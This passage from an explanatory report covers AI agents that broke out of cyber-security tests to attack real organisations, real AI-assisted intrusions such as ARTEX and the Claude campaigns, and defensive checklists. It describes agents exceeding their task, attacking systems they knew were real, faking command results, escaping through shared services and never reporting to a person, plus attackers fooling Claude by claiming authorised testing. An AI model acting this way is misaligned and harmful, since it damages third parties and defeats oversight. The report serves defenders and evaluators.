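| Instructions | Listed the targets but set no rules for using the internet | Wrongly said there was no internet | Allowed only the assigned flaw |
| Did agents know the targets were real? | Mixed evidence | Some did | Many did |

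The agents at AISI and Irregular could reach real systems because the network was open. None of them had to break out of a sandbox, so blocking outbound traffic would have prevented both incidents. But the open network doesn't explain why the agents attacked what they found, nor does it account for what happened at OpenAI, where the network was supposed to be closed.

The best evidence about impossible tasks comes from OpenAI. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of these tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, so the figures don't show that a task must be impossible to have this effect. At AISI, some misconfigured prompts led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. But agents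 also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the rule-breaking.

Unclear instructions probably contributed to the incidents at AISI and Irregular. AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but it included no rules for using the internet. Irregular gave models the simulated target's internal address, but Anthropic notes that Irregular's prompt set no limits on where to look. OpenAI's instructions were clearer, but its agents discussed them at length while looking for ways around them.

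Better instructions may still help. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions from its public products. These early experiments changed both at once, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

Persistence had a large effect at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on hard problems, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI found that training had also sometimes rewarded the model for probing off-limits systems, which it did more often as training went on. The model had also trained during a period when agents could use an earlier message board.

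The agents influenced one another too. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

### Whether the agents knew

Anthropic could read its models' reasoning in the Irregular tests. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but attacked anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. The research model stopped once it decided that its target was real. Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is weak because each of the three models had a different task.

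The evidence from OpenAI is clearer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded it was allowed. Some agents observed limits. When one asked the board for permission to email a real researcher, another vetoed the email as a deceptive approach to someone outside the test, and the first complied. At least one agent refused to join the attack. But in about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered reporting the attack to a person, and none did.

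These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often described the agents too charitably. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

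An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by changing one factor at a time on a fully closed network. For example, it could give half the agents a solvable task and the other half an impossible one, with the same instructions and budget.

### Realism against containment

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it to look up flaws, download tools and hide their traffic in public services. A test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do.

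Most tests can run on a closed network with little loss. AISI's later Zero Energy range had no internet access, and both Astra models still solved it. A model that succeeds without the internet would probably do at least as well with it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may only have lacked a tool. Evaluators can make this less likely by installing common tools and saving copies of useful websites in advance.

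Evaluators also have to choose which safeguards to turn off. A classifier that blocks all hacking would make a hacking test pointless, but evaluators can leave on a monitor that blocks only actions outside the test network, because it need not affect the score.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous because a model that often encounters convincing fake companies may mistake a real one for a fake, particularly if it has been told there is no internet access. Evaluators should therefore tell a model that it is in a closed simulation only after checking that this is true.

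Stronger containment may not be enough as models improve. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The OpenAI case supports this view, because the agents escaped through a new flaw soon after the company had closed an old one. Developers also need to train models to stay within limits when a task seems impossible. A short trial can't show that the training worked. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean runs, and the Irregular incidents were much rarer, occurring in about one run in 23,500.

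### What to check before a test

This checklist is for anyone who lets an AI agent attack a system, including a company that uses an AI penetration tester on its own network.

1. Block all outbound traffic, allow only the destinations the test needs, and then try to get out from inside. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had done this carefully enough to find the open connection. Treat every shared service as a possible exit, and give each run its own copy of the package store so that agents can't use it to communicate. Put a second network block outside the sandbox, where an agent that takes over its own machine can't remove it.

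2. Give each run throwaway credentials that work only for that run, and cancel them when it ends. OpenAI's agents turned a shared login for the package store into administrator access. On 19 July, agents running another model found keys that earlier ones had left in the store and used them to regain that access. Delete files and accounts left by one run before the next one starts.

3. Check every invented name against real ones, including companies, websites, email addresses and software packages. Repeat the check before each run, because someone may have registered the name since the last one. A safer approach is for the evaluator to register the names itself, or to use website endings such as ".test", which nobody can register. The model may then guess that it is in a test, but that is a small price for most measurements.

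4. Show that each task has a solution by having a person or a script solve it in the intended way, in the exact set-up the model will use. Remove broken tasks, and let the model answer that a task seems impossible without having to keep trying. An evaluator that simply removes every task no model has solved will also lose the hardest valid ones.

5. Write down what the model may attack, how it may use any internet access, and what to do if a target might be real. The instruction should be to stop and report it, and the model needs a simple way to do so. Some of OpenAI's agents considered reporting the attack but saw no easy way to reach a person.

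6. Monitor the edge of the network while the test runs. If an alarm that looks for hacking wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, staff would have had about 1,400 false alarms to check for six real ones. A connection to an unapproved outside address is a much clearer signal. Store the logs where agents can't change them, because about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked command results. The ones they found were small experiments, but agents could use the same method to hide an attack.

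7. Name a person on every shift who can stop the test without asking anyone, and rehearse stopping all of it at once. If that person can't tell whether an alert is serious, the test should stop. Someone who doesn't need the results should decide when it can restart, and should first ask what the agents were trying to do. When OpenAI restarted ExploitGym in July, the impossible tasks were still in it.

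8. Agree in advance who will notify the developer, the evaluator, the owners of any affected systems and the authorities. Keep a list of contacts at the services that agents are most likely to misuse, such as code-hosting sites and package registries. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, but it was still trying to reach one of the companies when it published its account on 30 July.

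### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Not every escape from a test will count as a critical safety incident under these laws, so a developer should get legal advice on the definitions before testing starts.

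These duties fall on the developer, even though an outside evaluator may be the first to learn of an incident. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, six days after discovering them. A contract for outside testing should require the evaluator to tell the developer about an incident within 24 hours, even if the evaluator doesn't yet know what happened. The owner of a hacked system should be told just as quickly, whether or not the law requires it, because an attacker can use stolen credentials until someone replaces them.

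## What attacks carried out with AI have shown defenders

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do well in a test. By then, criminals and spies had been deliberately using AI models to break into networks for about a year. Defenders studying these intrusions need to know how the attackers got in, which steps the AI and people each carried out, what exposed the attack, and whether outsiders can check the account, but few public accounts cover all of this.

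### An extortion campaign run with Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the data, rather than encrypting the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

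The agent scanned large numbers of the gateways that staff use to log in from home and collected login details. Once inside, Claude helped choose which data to steal, read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The person set the goal and told Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

Anthropic found the activity on its own service, banned the accounts and built a classifier to catch similar misuse. Its report describes in detail what the model did, but it names no victims, and the sample ransom note it includes is a simulation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many victims paid or how well their networks were protected. A second login step on the gateways, such as a code from a phone, would probably have stopped many of the break-ins. A slower, quieter attacker wouldn't have the code either, so this step would work just as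 well against them.

### GTG-1002 and the missing evidence

Three months later, Anthropic reported on an espionage group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

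People chose the targets and built a harness that split each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it worked for a security firm doing a legitimate test, so each task looked harmless by itself. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried login details and sorted the data it found. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scanning to breaking in.

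Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the work to the AI, but the meaning of that figure depends on what counts as work. If an agent runs 95 commands and a person makes five decisions, the AI has taken 95% of the actions, but the person has decided whom to attack, whether to break in and what to steal. The figure is better evidence that AI reduces an espionage group's need for skilled staff than that it eliminates that need.

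Claude also invented results. It sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because people had to check the findings. But defenders shouldn't rely on it, because invented results slow attackers down mainly when the results are hard to check. A harness can check a password by trying it, much as XBOW's fixed tests weed out false bug reports.

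Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which other organisations could use to search their own logs for the same attacker. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much useful work from models that often refused or frustrated everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct the report's figure of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

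The report partly addresses the complaint about evidence, since Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could examine material the public could not. Everyone else has to trust the company, which benefits when people think its models are powerful. Later evidence has weakened Tentler's doubt more than Beaumont's. AISI has since watched models complete long attacks on simulated networks, so the story is no longer hard to believe, but those tests don't confirm what happened in this campaign.

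The lack of detail also limits what defenders can learn from the campaign. Without knowing how the successful attacks differed from the failed ones, nobody can say which control determined the outcome. A few successes against about 30 targets are also weak evidence for the claim in *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a GitLab executive, that attackers have the upper hand.

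Anthropic could expose both campaigns because the attackers used its model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no trace with the model's developer.

### An unskilled attacker and 600 firewalls

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These firewalls sit between a company's network and the internet, and often handle remote logins. The figure counts devices, so the number of organisations affected may be lower.

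The attacker got in through firewalls whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker used commercial AI services to write much of the software and to produce step-by-step plans, which a person then followed. In some networks the attacker copied the database of staff accounts and targeted the backup systems, steps that often come shortly before a ransomware attack.

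The attacker had left plans, tools and victims' data on an unprotected server. The public evidence is better here than in Anthropic's cases because these files record failures as well as successes. They show an attacker with little skill who rarely got past a well-maintained system and usually moved on to an easier target.

Either closing the management page to the internet or requiring a second login step would have blocked the route Amazon describes. Neither depends on noticing the attacker, so both would also work against a patient expert using the same route. But some attackers may not move on when they are blocked. This one was looking for any victim, while a spy may want a particular one. Agents also make persistence cheap. If another day of trying costs a few dollars, an attacker can keep working on a difficult target while other agents attack easier ones.

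### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

The attacker in the firewall case had to assemble an AI toolkit, but since the summer anyone has been able to download one. ARTEX is a free harness in which several AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion after a person describes the goal in ordinary language. Security agencies call such software an agentic offensive framework.

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. Criminals and spies had begun to abuse it by August, according to the FBI's warning of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and withdrew the code on 8 October, as Greig reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). Copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup's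 *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of them first seen after the withdrawal. The count includes panels run by researchers and legitimate testers as well as attackers.

ARTEX works with outside models, including Claude and GPT. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' servers that investigators could examine. These models are cheap and did not visibly resist requests when the user described the job as penetration testing. The agents run on ordinary commercial and open models, although the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) call them "super intelligence" agents in their warnings.

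#### Who used it, and how they got in

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the ARTEX framework, including a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon and a North Korean group it calls Onyx Sleet. The groups used it to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks and attacking logins and web applications. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a criminal group the company calls Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October.

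According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. The agents do the searching and much of the breaking in. The FBI found that the agents are good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that one department built and the security team forgot. For the travel company, the weak point might be a page that hotels use to update their prices and that nobody has examined for years.

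In some cases, attackers didn't need to break in because they could use leaked keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched public code on GitHub for secret keys developers had accidentally left there, then used them to act inside the victims' systems with the permissions of a trusted application. Keeping keys out of public code would have prevented this, and revoking a leaked key promptly would have limited it. Restricting each key to one small job also limits what an attacker can do with it. These measures work even when the attacker is hard to detect.

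Ordinary protection on individual machines also helped. The FBI reports that it blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. But AI agents looked for machines without it, so a company that protects 95% of its computers may find an attacker on the other 5%.

#### How fast, and how much damage

Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. These were presumably among the fastest, so three hours is not typical, but that speed still matters for staffing. If a company's security team works from nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour attack that begins at a random time has about a 67% chance of starting and finishing while nobody is at work. An attack that takes a person two weeks would overlap with many working days.

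In one of the FBI's two examples of damage, attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The other involved customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI's document describes access to more than 2,250 further organisations' systems, but the text reprinted six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers to attempted sign-ins to the same number. Because attempted sign-ins may not have succeeded, it is safest to treat 2,250 as the number of targets until someone publishes the number of successful logins.

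Google's researchers saw similar tools in use. Their *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, gave advice on repairing the damage, and they followed it with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. According to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), the second report found that a framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself during real intrusions.

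CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). The evidence that attackers use these frameworks widely is strong, because several governments and companies report it separately, but there is little good evidence about how often the attackers succeed.

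### The attack on the European Commission

On 19 November, the European Commission confirmed that it had been targeted in an attack carried out with AI tools, after Politico reported the story that morning using sources inside the EU. Much of the coverage combined the two accounts, although they are not equally authoritative. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) keeps them separate. Further details of Politico's account appear in The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), Lyon's *LIVE* (2026) and Inside IT's *EU-Kommission bestätigt Cyberangriff* (2026).

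| | Confirmed by the Commission | Reported by Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | First signs on 22 October | CERT-EU found the attack in early November |
| Tool | AI tools, not named | ARTEX, identified by CERT-EU according to an EU official |
| Disruption | Took several services offline as a precaution | Payroll, leave, medical reimbursement and translation disrupted for more than ten days |
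| Data | No evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly | Thieves may have taken some employees' personal data |
| Ransom | Knows of no demand | – |

Both dates may be right if the first signs appeared in October and CERT-EU recognised the attack only in November. The Commission said there was no evidence of a broad breach and that it had notified affected individuals, which can both be true if the breach was narrow. The summary of Arghire's *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (2026) shortens this to no evidence of a data breach, which is a stronger claim than the Commission's spokesperson made.

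The Commission itself switched services off, and it may have kept them off while it checked other systems, so the ten days of disruption don't measure how much damage the attackers did. Outsiders may be unable to tell a cautious response to a small intrusion from a slow recovery after a serious one. The lesson for other organisations is to decide in advance how they would pay staff if the personnel system had to go offline for two weeks.

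Neither account explains how the attackers got in, how far the agents worked without help, or which alarm exposed them, so nobody outside the investigation can say which control would have stopped the attack. The Commission defended its silence in October by saying that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is reasonable during an attack, but a technical account after the investigation would help other defenders far more than the name of the tool.

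### What Britain's cyber agency found

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest general description of AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had observed a marked rise in such attacks across several sectors since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Some caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold from which people or agents could continue the attack (Faisal, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, 2026).

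None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. Compared with people, the frameworks worked faster, searched more exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. A few days earlier, the NCSC's chief technology officer had described the activity as "low sophistication but high volume and high pace" (Whitehouse, *CTO at NCSC Summary*, 2026).

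An old weakness can become much more dangerous when attackers can find it faster. Suppose a company accidentally publishes a key and takes 30 days to notice. If attackers need a year on average to find such a key, and are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that they find it before the company notices is about 8%. If exhaustive searching cuts the average to one day, the chance is nearly 100%. Revoking the key within an hour would reduce it to about 4%. This is why the NCSC can say that the danger has grown even though ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

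#### Why the picture changed so quickly

Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC was launching its annual review that day. A chapter of the review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), states that the review covers the year to 31 August, so that period ended just before the rise began.

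The two statements also measure different things. AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total number of attacks stays the same, if criminals who used to work by hand switch to ARTEX. Some of the rise may also come from better recognition, because once investigators knew in October what ARTEX looked like, they could identify it in September's incidents. A monthly count of all successful intrusions, with or without AI, would help separate these explanations. The reports from the FBI and CISA make it unlikely that better recognition accounts for the whole rise.

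The NCSC's annual review says that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their networks and can change them. David Chismon of the NCSC, who co-wrote the November findings, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both predictions can be right, since owning a network helps only an organisation that knows what is on it and can change it quickly.

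### Signs that an AI agent is attacking

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), an update of 5 December, describes behaviour that suggests an AI agent is involved. An agent makes decisions faster than a person, changes and resends a failed request almost at once, and uses new login details as soon as it finds them. CISA adds sudden bursts of activity, security tools that stop working, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it.

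ARTEX can also leave its own name in network requests and file names, number its files in sequence, and create accounts within seconds. The next table gives an innocent explanation for each kind of sign and a judgement of how useful it would be for detecting a quieter attacker.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Use against a quieter attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of requests | Faulty software or a permitted scan | Low, because the attacker can slow down |
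| Failed request quickly changed and resent | A developer's automatic tests | Low, for the same reason |
| Framework's name in requests or files | A permitted penetration test | Almost none, because names are easy to change |
| New login details used from a strange machine | Staff travel or a new server | Fair, because stolen details are useless until someone uses them |
| Security tools switched off | Maintenance | Fair, but a careful attacker may leave them alone |
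| Unusual outgoing traffic | New software or a backup | Fair, because stolen data has to leave somehow |

The FBI warns that attackers may disguise the label their software sends, sometimes with reassuring words such as "authorized". A company should therefore check every apparent security test against a list of the tests it has commissioned. The FBI's lists of suspicious network addresses are more useful for searching old logs than as a permanent blocklist, because a cloud provider may later give the same address to an innocent customer.

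Attackers can make an AI agent harder to detect by slowing it down. Suppose an agent needs 500 requests to examine a website. At two a second, it finishes in about four minutes and sets off an alarm. At one every two minutes, it takes almost 17 hours and looks much more like an ordinary visitor. The wait would hold up a human attacker, but an automated framework can examine hundreds of companies in parallel and lose little time overall. Defenders therefore can't assume that attackers' need for speed will make these tools easy to detect.

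Slowing down helps an attacker less against a decoy. The company can leave a fake key where an intruder would find it and set an alarm to sound if anyone uses it. No employee or program has a reason to use the key, so there should be few false alarms. Agents that try every option are particularly likely to use it, although a careful attacker might recognise the trap.

The Hugging Face break-in showed that alarms help only if someone responds in time. The NCSC calls the frameworks easy to detect, but the FBI warns that their speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate before the attack succeeds.

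### Attacks that nobody has described

All of these cases involve attackers who were caught. Anthropic learned of the two Claude campaigns because the attackers used its service, and Amazon's evidence came from a server that its owner forgot to protect. The finding that attackers favour DeepSeek's models depends on the ARTEX servers investigators could access. More careful attackers may use different and better models.

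The distortion can be large. Suppose there are 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders detect half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones. The public record then contains 50 noisy attacks and five quiet ones, so about 91% of known attacks are noisy, although the true share is half. The NCSC's finding that AI-driven attacks are easy to detect could be distorted in the same way, since the agency can't report how noisy undetected attacks are.

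Some victims of Irregular's faulty tests hadn't noticed the attacks, but Irregular's evasion exercises gave slight evidence that new models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in.

Other biases make AI attackers look more successful than they are. An agent that fails to get past a login page is usually recorded in a log but not reported in the news. An attack also gets more attention if someone can blame AI for it. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, banks and American air traffic in the same week that the FBI warned about ARTEX, and some people wondered whether they were connected. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence of a connection had emerged.

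A company can measure how many intrusions it misses by hiring a red team to run some slowly and others at full speed, without warning the staff who watch for attacks. The red team knows when each intrusion began and how far it got, so it can count the ones that nobody noticed. Ten slow intrusions are enough for a rough estimate. If the staff miss all ten, the company can be 95% confident that they would catch fewer than about 26% of similar attacks.

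## Preparing an organisation for AI-driven attacks

When AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It expects open-weight models to have similar skill during 2027 and warns that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

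Most of the recommended measures are old. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States told leaders to reduce what attackers can reach, patch faster, deal with old systems, tighten logins and prepare for break-ins. The table lists these measures in order and adds limits on the organisation's own AI agents and a channel for outsiders to report flaws. Measures that block attackers mostly come before those that depend on noticing them, because blocking also works at night and against intruders who are hard to detect.

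| Step | Complete when |
|---|---|
| 1. Find and shrink what the internet can reach | An outside scan finds nothing missing from the organisation's list, and every entry has a named owner |
| 2. Remove forgotten keys and strengthen logins | A search of all code finds no working key, and no remote login accepts a password alone |
| 3. Patch faster | The last ten urgent patches for internet-facing systems each went in within a day |
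| 4. Limit the organisation's AI agents | A tester who hijacks an agent can't reach anything outside its written limits, and staff can stop it within a minute |
| 5. Detect and contain intruders | A simulated password theft at 3 a.m. on a Sunday leads to an isolated machine and a locked account within five minutes |
| 6. Rehearse | The organisation meets the pass marks set out below |
| 7. Open a channel for flaw reports | A stranger's test report reaches an engineer within two working days |

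### What the internet can reach

The NCSC tells technical teams to start with internet-facing systems, then deal with old ones they can't maintain, and then strengthen the rest of the network. The travel company would begin by listing every service outsiders can reach and having someone scan its addresses from outside. Suppose the list has 14 services but the scan finds 17. The three missing from the list are the page where hotels update their prices, a test copy of the website, and a login page for a contractor who left years ago. They are probably the most dangerous, because nobody has been maintaining them.

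US federal agencies must now continuously identify and tag their internet-reachable systems and update their lists of exposed addresses and domain names every quarter, according to Inside Privacy. A company that relied on a quarterly list alone could miss a new mistake for three months. A weekly scan costs little and would catch it much sooner.

The company should disconnect from the internet anything that customers and partners don't need. NCSC New Zealand considers administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial controls especially risky to leave online. For whatever remains, the British NCSC asks whether the owner knows about it, maintains it fast enough, can detect suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the British agency advises planning to replace or remove it, and assuming in the meantime that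 an attacker may already control it. Other machines should therefore stop accepting logins from it.

The NCSC also suggests moving many services behind a corporate VPN, an encrypted gateway that staff must log in to first. Attackers then have one target instead of many, but anyone who breaks into the gateway may reach everything behind it. Many of the 600 firewalls that one unskilled attacker broke into in early 2026 probably served as gateways of this kind. Organisations should patch the gateway before anything else.

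### Forgotten keys and weak logins

According to Martin, the NCSC warned in November that attackers using AI can find in minutes a key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company should search the whole history of its code, because a key deleted from the current version often survives in older ones. It should revoke every key it finds, even if nobody seems to have misused it. New keys should expire automatically, so that a forgotten one stops working.

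The NCSC recommends passkeys for logins where possible and a second login step elsewhere, especially for administrators and remote access. A passkey is a secret that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect it. Organisations also need to enforce such protection after buying it. Michael Jepson, head of penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, says in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* that testers commonly find weak passwords and poorly enforced second login steps.

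The company also has to limit what an intruder can do with one stolen login. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes how intruders commonly get from one laptop to a whole network. Support staff log in to employees' machines with powerful accounts. Each login can leave a reusable form of the password in the machine's memory, where an intruder may collect it.

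Two Windows features block much of this. Credential Guard keeps those secrets where an intruder can't read them. LAPS gives every machine a different local administrator password, so a password stolen from one doesn't work on the others. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had turned Credential Guard off in Zero Energy for technical reasons. The models' success there is therefore not evidence that they could get past Credential Guard.

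### Why patch speed matters

Suppose that attackers take an average of five days to exploit a flaw after the software's maker releases a patch, and that an unexploited flaw has the same chance of being exploited each day. The time to exploitation then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that attackers exploit the flaw within *t* days is 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/5</sup>. The next table gives the results for this average and two others.

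| Time to patch | Average of 1 day to exploitation | Average of 5 days | Average of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | over 99% | over 99% | 76% |
| 14 days | over 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 3 days | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 days | 86% | 33% | 6% |
| Half a day | 39% | 10% | 2% |

If AI cuts the average time to exploit a vulnerability from 30 days to five, the chance that a company patching in two weeks will be too late rises from 37% to 94%. To get back to its old level of risk, the company would have to patch in a little over two days.

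The 43 days in the first row is a measured figure, which Paubox gives as the median time organisations took to fully fix flaws on a US list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The averages for exploitation are still invented, but a company could replace them by checking how long after each patch the flaws in the products it uses appeared on the list. That would overstate the danger of a typical flaw, since many flaws are never exploited, but it could also understate how quickly attacks begin, since flaws can appear on the list long after the first attack.

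The model also doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In those cases, the company has to isolate the system or switch off the affected feature. Exploitation somewhere in the world also doesn't mean that attackers have reached this company.

#### The new deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive ordering civilian federal agencies to patch according to risk. CISA said it acted because AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Agencies must judge the risk by whether the system is open to the public, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. They must also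 check whether anyone has already broken in, which matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

The previous US deadlines were about two weeks, according to Automox, which sells patching software. In the five-day model, patching in three days instead of 14 cuts the chance of exploitation before the patch from 94% to 45%. The NCSC now goes further and asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Its earlier guidance allowed five days, according to The Stack, and in the model the chance of exploitation by then is 63%.

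Few flaws need this treatment. At one large federal agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Paubox. This makes the directive a good model for private companies, though it doesn't bind them. Sorting flaws this way will become more important as their number grows. Britain's cyber chief said in November that the project behind the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, as Martin reports. No ordinary company could assess each of those by hand. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC recommends automatic updates where possible.

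### When a hurried patch does the damage

A patch can break the system it is meant to protect. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned in August that faster patching could cause operational problems if firms' testing and recovery don't keep up. Whitehouse included the warning in a weekly summary in September.

November's outages at Microsoft 365, banks, American air traffic control and the US National Security Agency made this risk look more immediate. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. However, the US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the National Security Agency's outage, saying the agency had been fixing flaws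 found with AI. This one official example shows that hurried patching can disrupt even an expert organisation, but it does not show how often that happens.

A company can roughly compare the risk of patching late with the risk of patching in a hurry. Suppose a break-in costs $1 million, and that if attackers exploit a flaw in the VPN gateway before the company patches it, there is a 10% chance they reach this company. Patching in half a day instead of 14 days lowers the chance of exploitation by 84 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by about $84,000. If hurrying adds a 3% chance of a $50,000 outage, its expected cost is $1,500, so the company should hurry. For an internal print server, the chance of an attacker reaching it might be 0.1%. Hurrying would then save only about $840, so the company should test the patch first.

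Even an urgent patch can go out in stages. If the travel company has two gateways, it can patch one, send a tenth of its staff through it for an hour, and then patch the other. It should keep the old version ready to restore. If it can't test an urgent patch quickly, disconnecting the system for a few hours may be safer than installing the patch untested or leaving the system online without it.

### The organisation's own AI agents

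An intruder who hijacks a company's AI agent can use everything the agent is permitted to access. In guidance from August, the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, according to DIGIT. An agent that only suggests hotels needs far less access than one that changes bookings. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the guidance also calls for a sandbox, human oversight, monitoring and a way to shut the agent down in an emergency.

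Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* reports that the Five Eyes countries separately advise giving an agent only the access it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The travel company could give its assistant a payment permission that expires after one booking. A hostile web page could still hijack the assistant during that booking, so the permission should also have a spending limit and work only for the hotel the customer chose.

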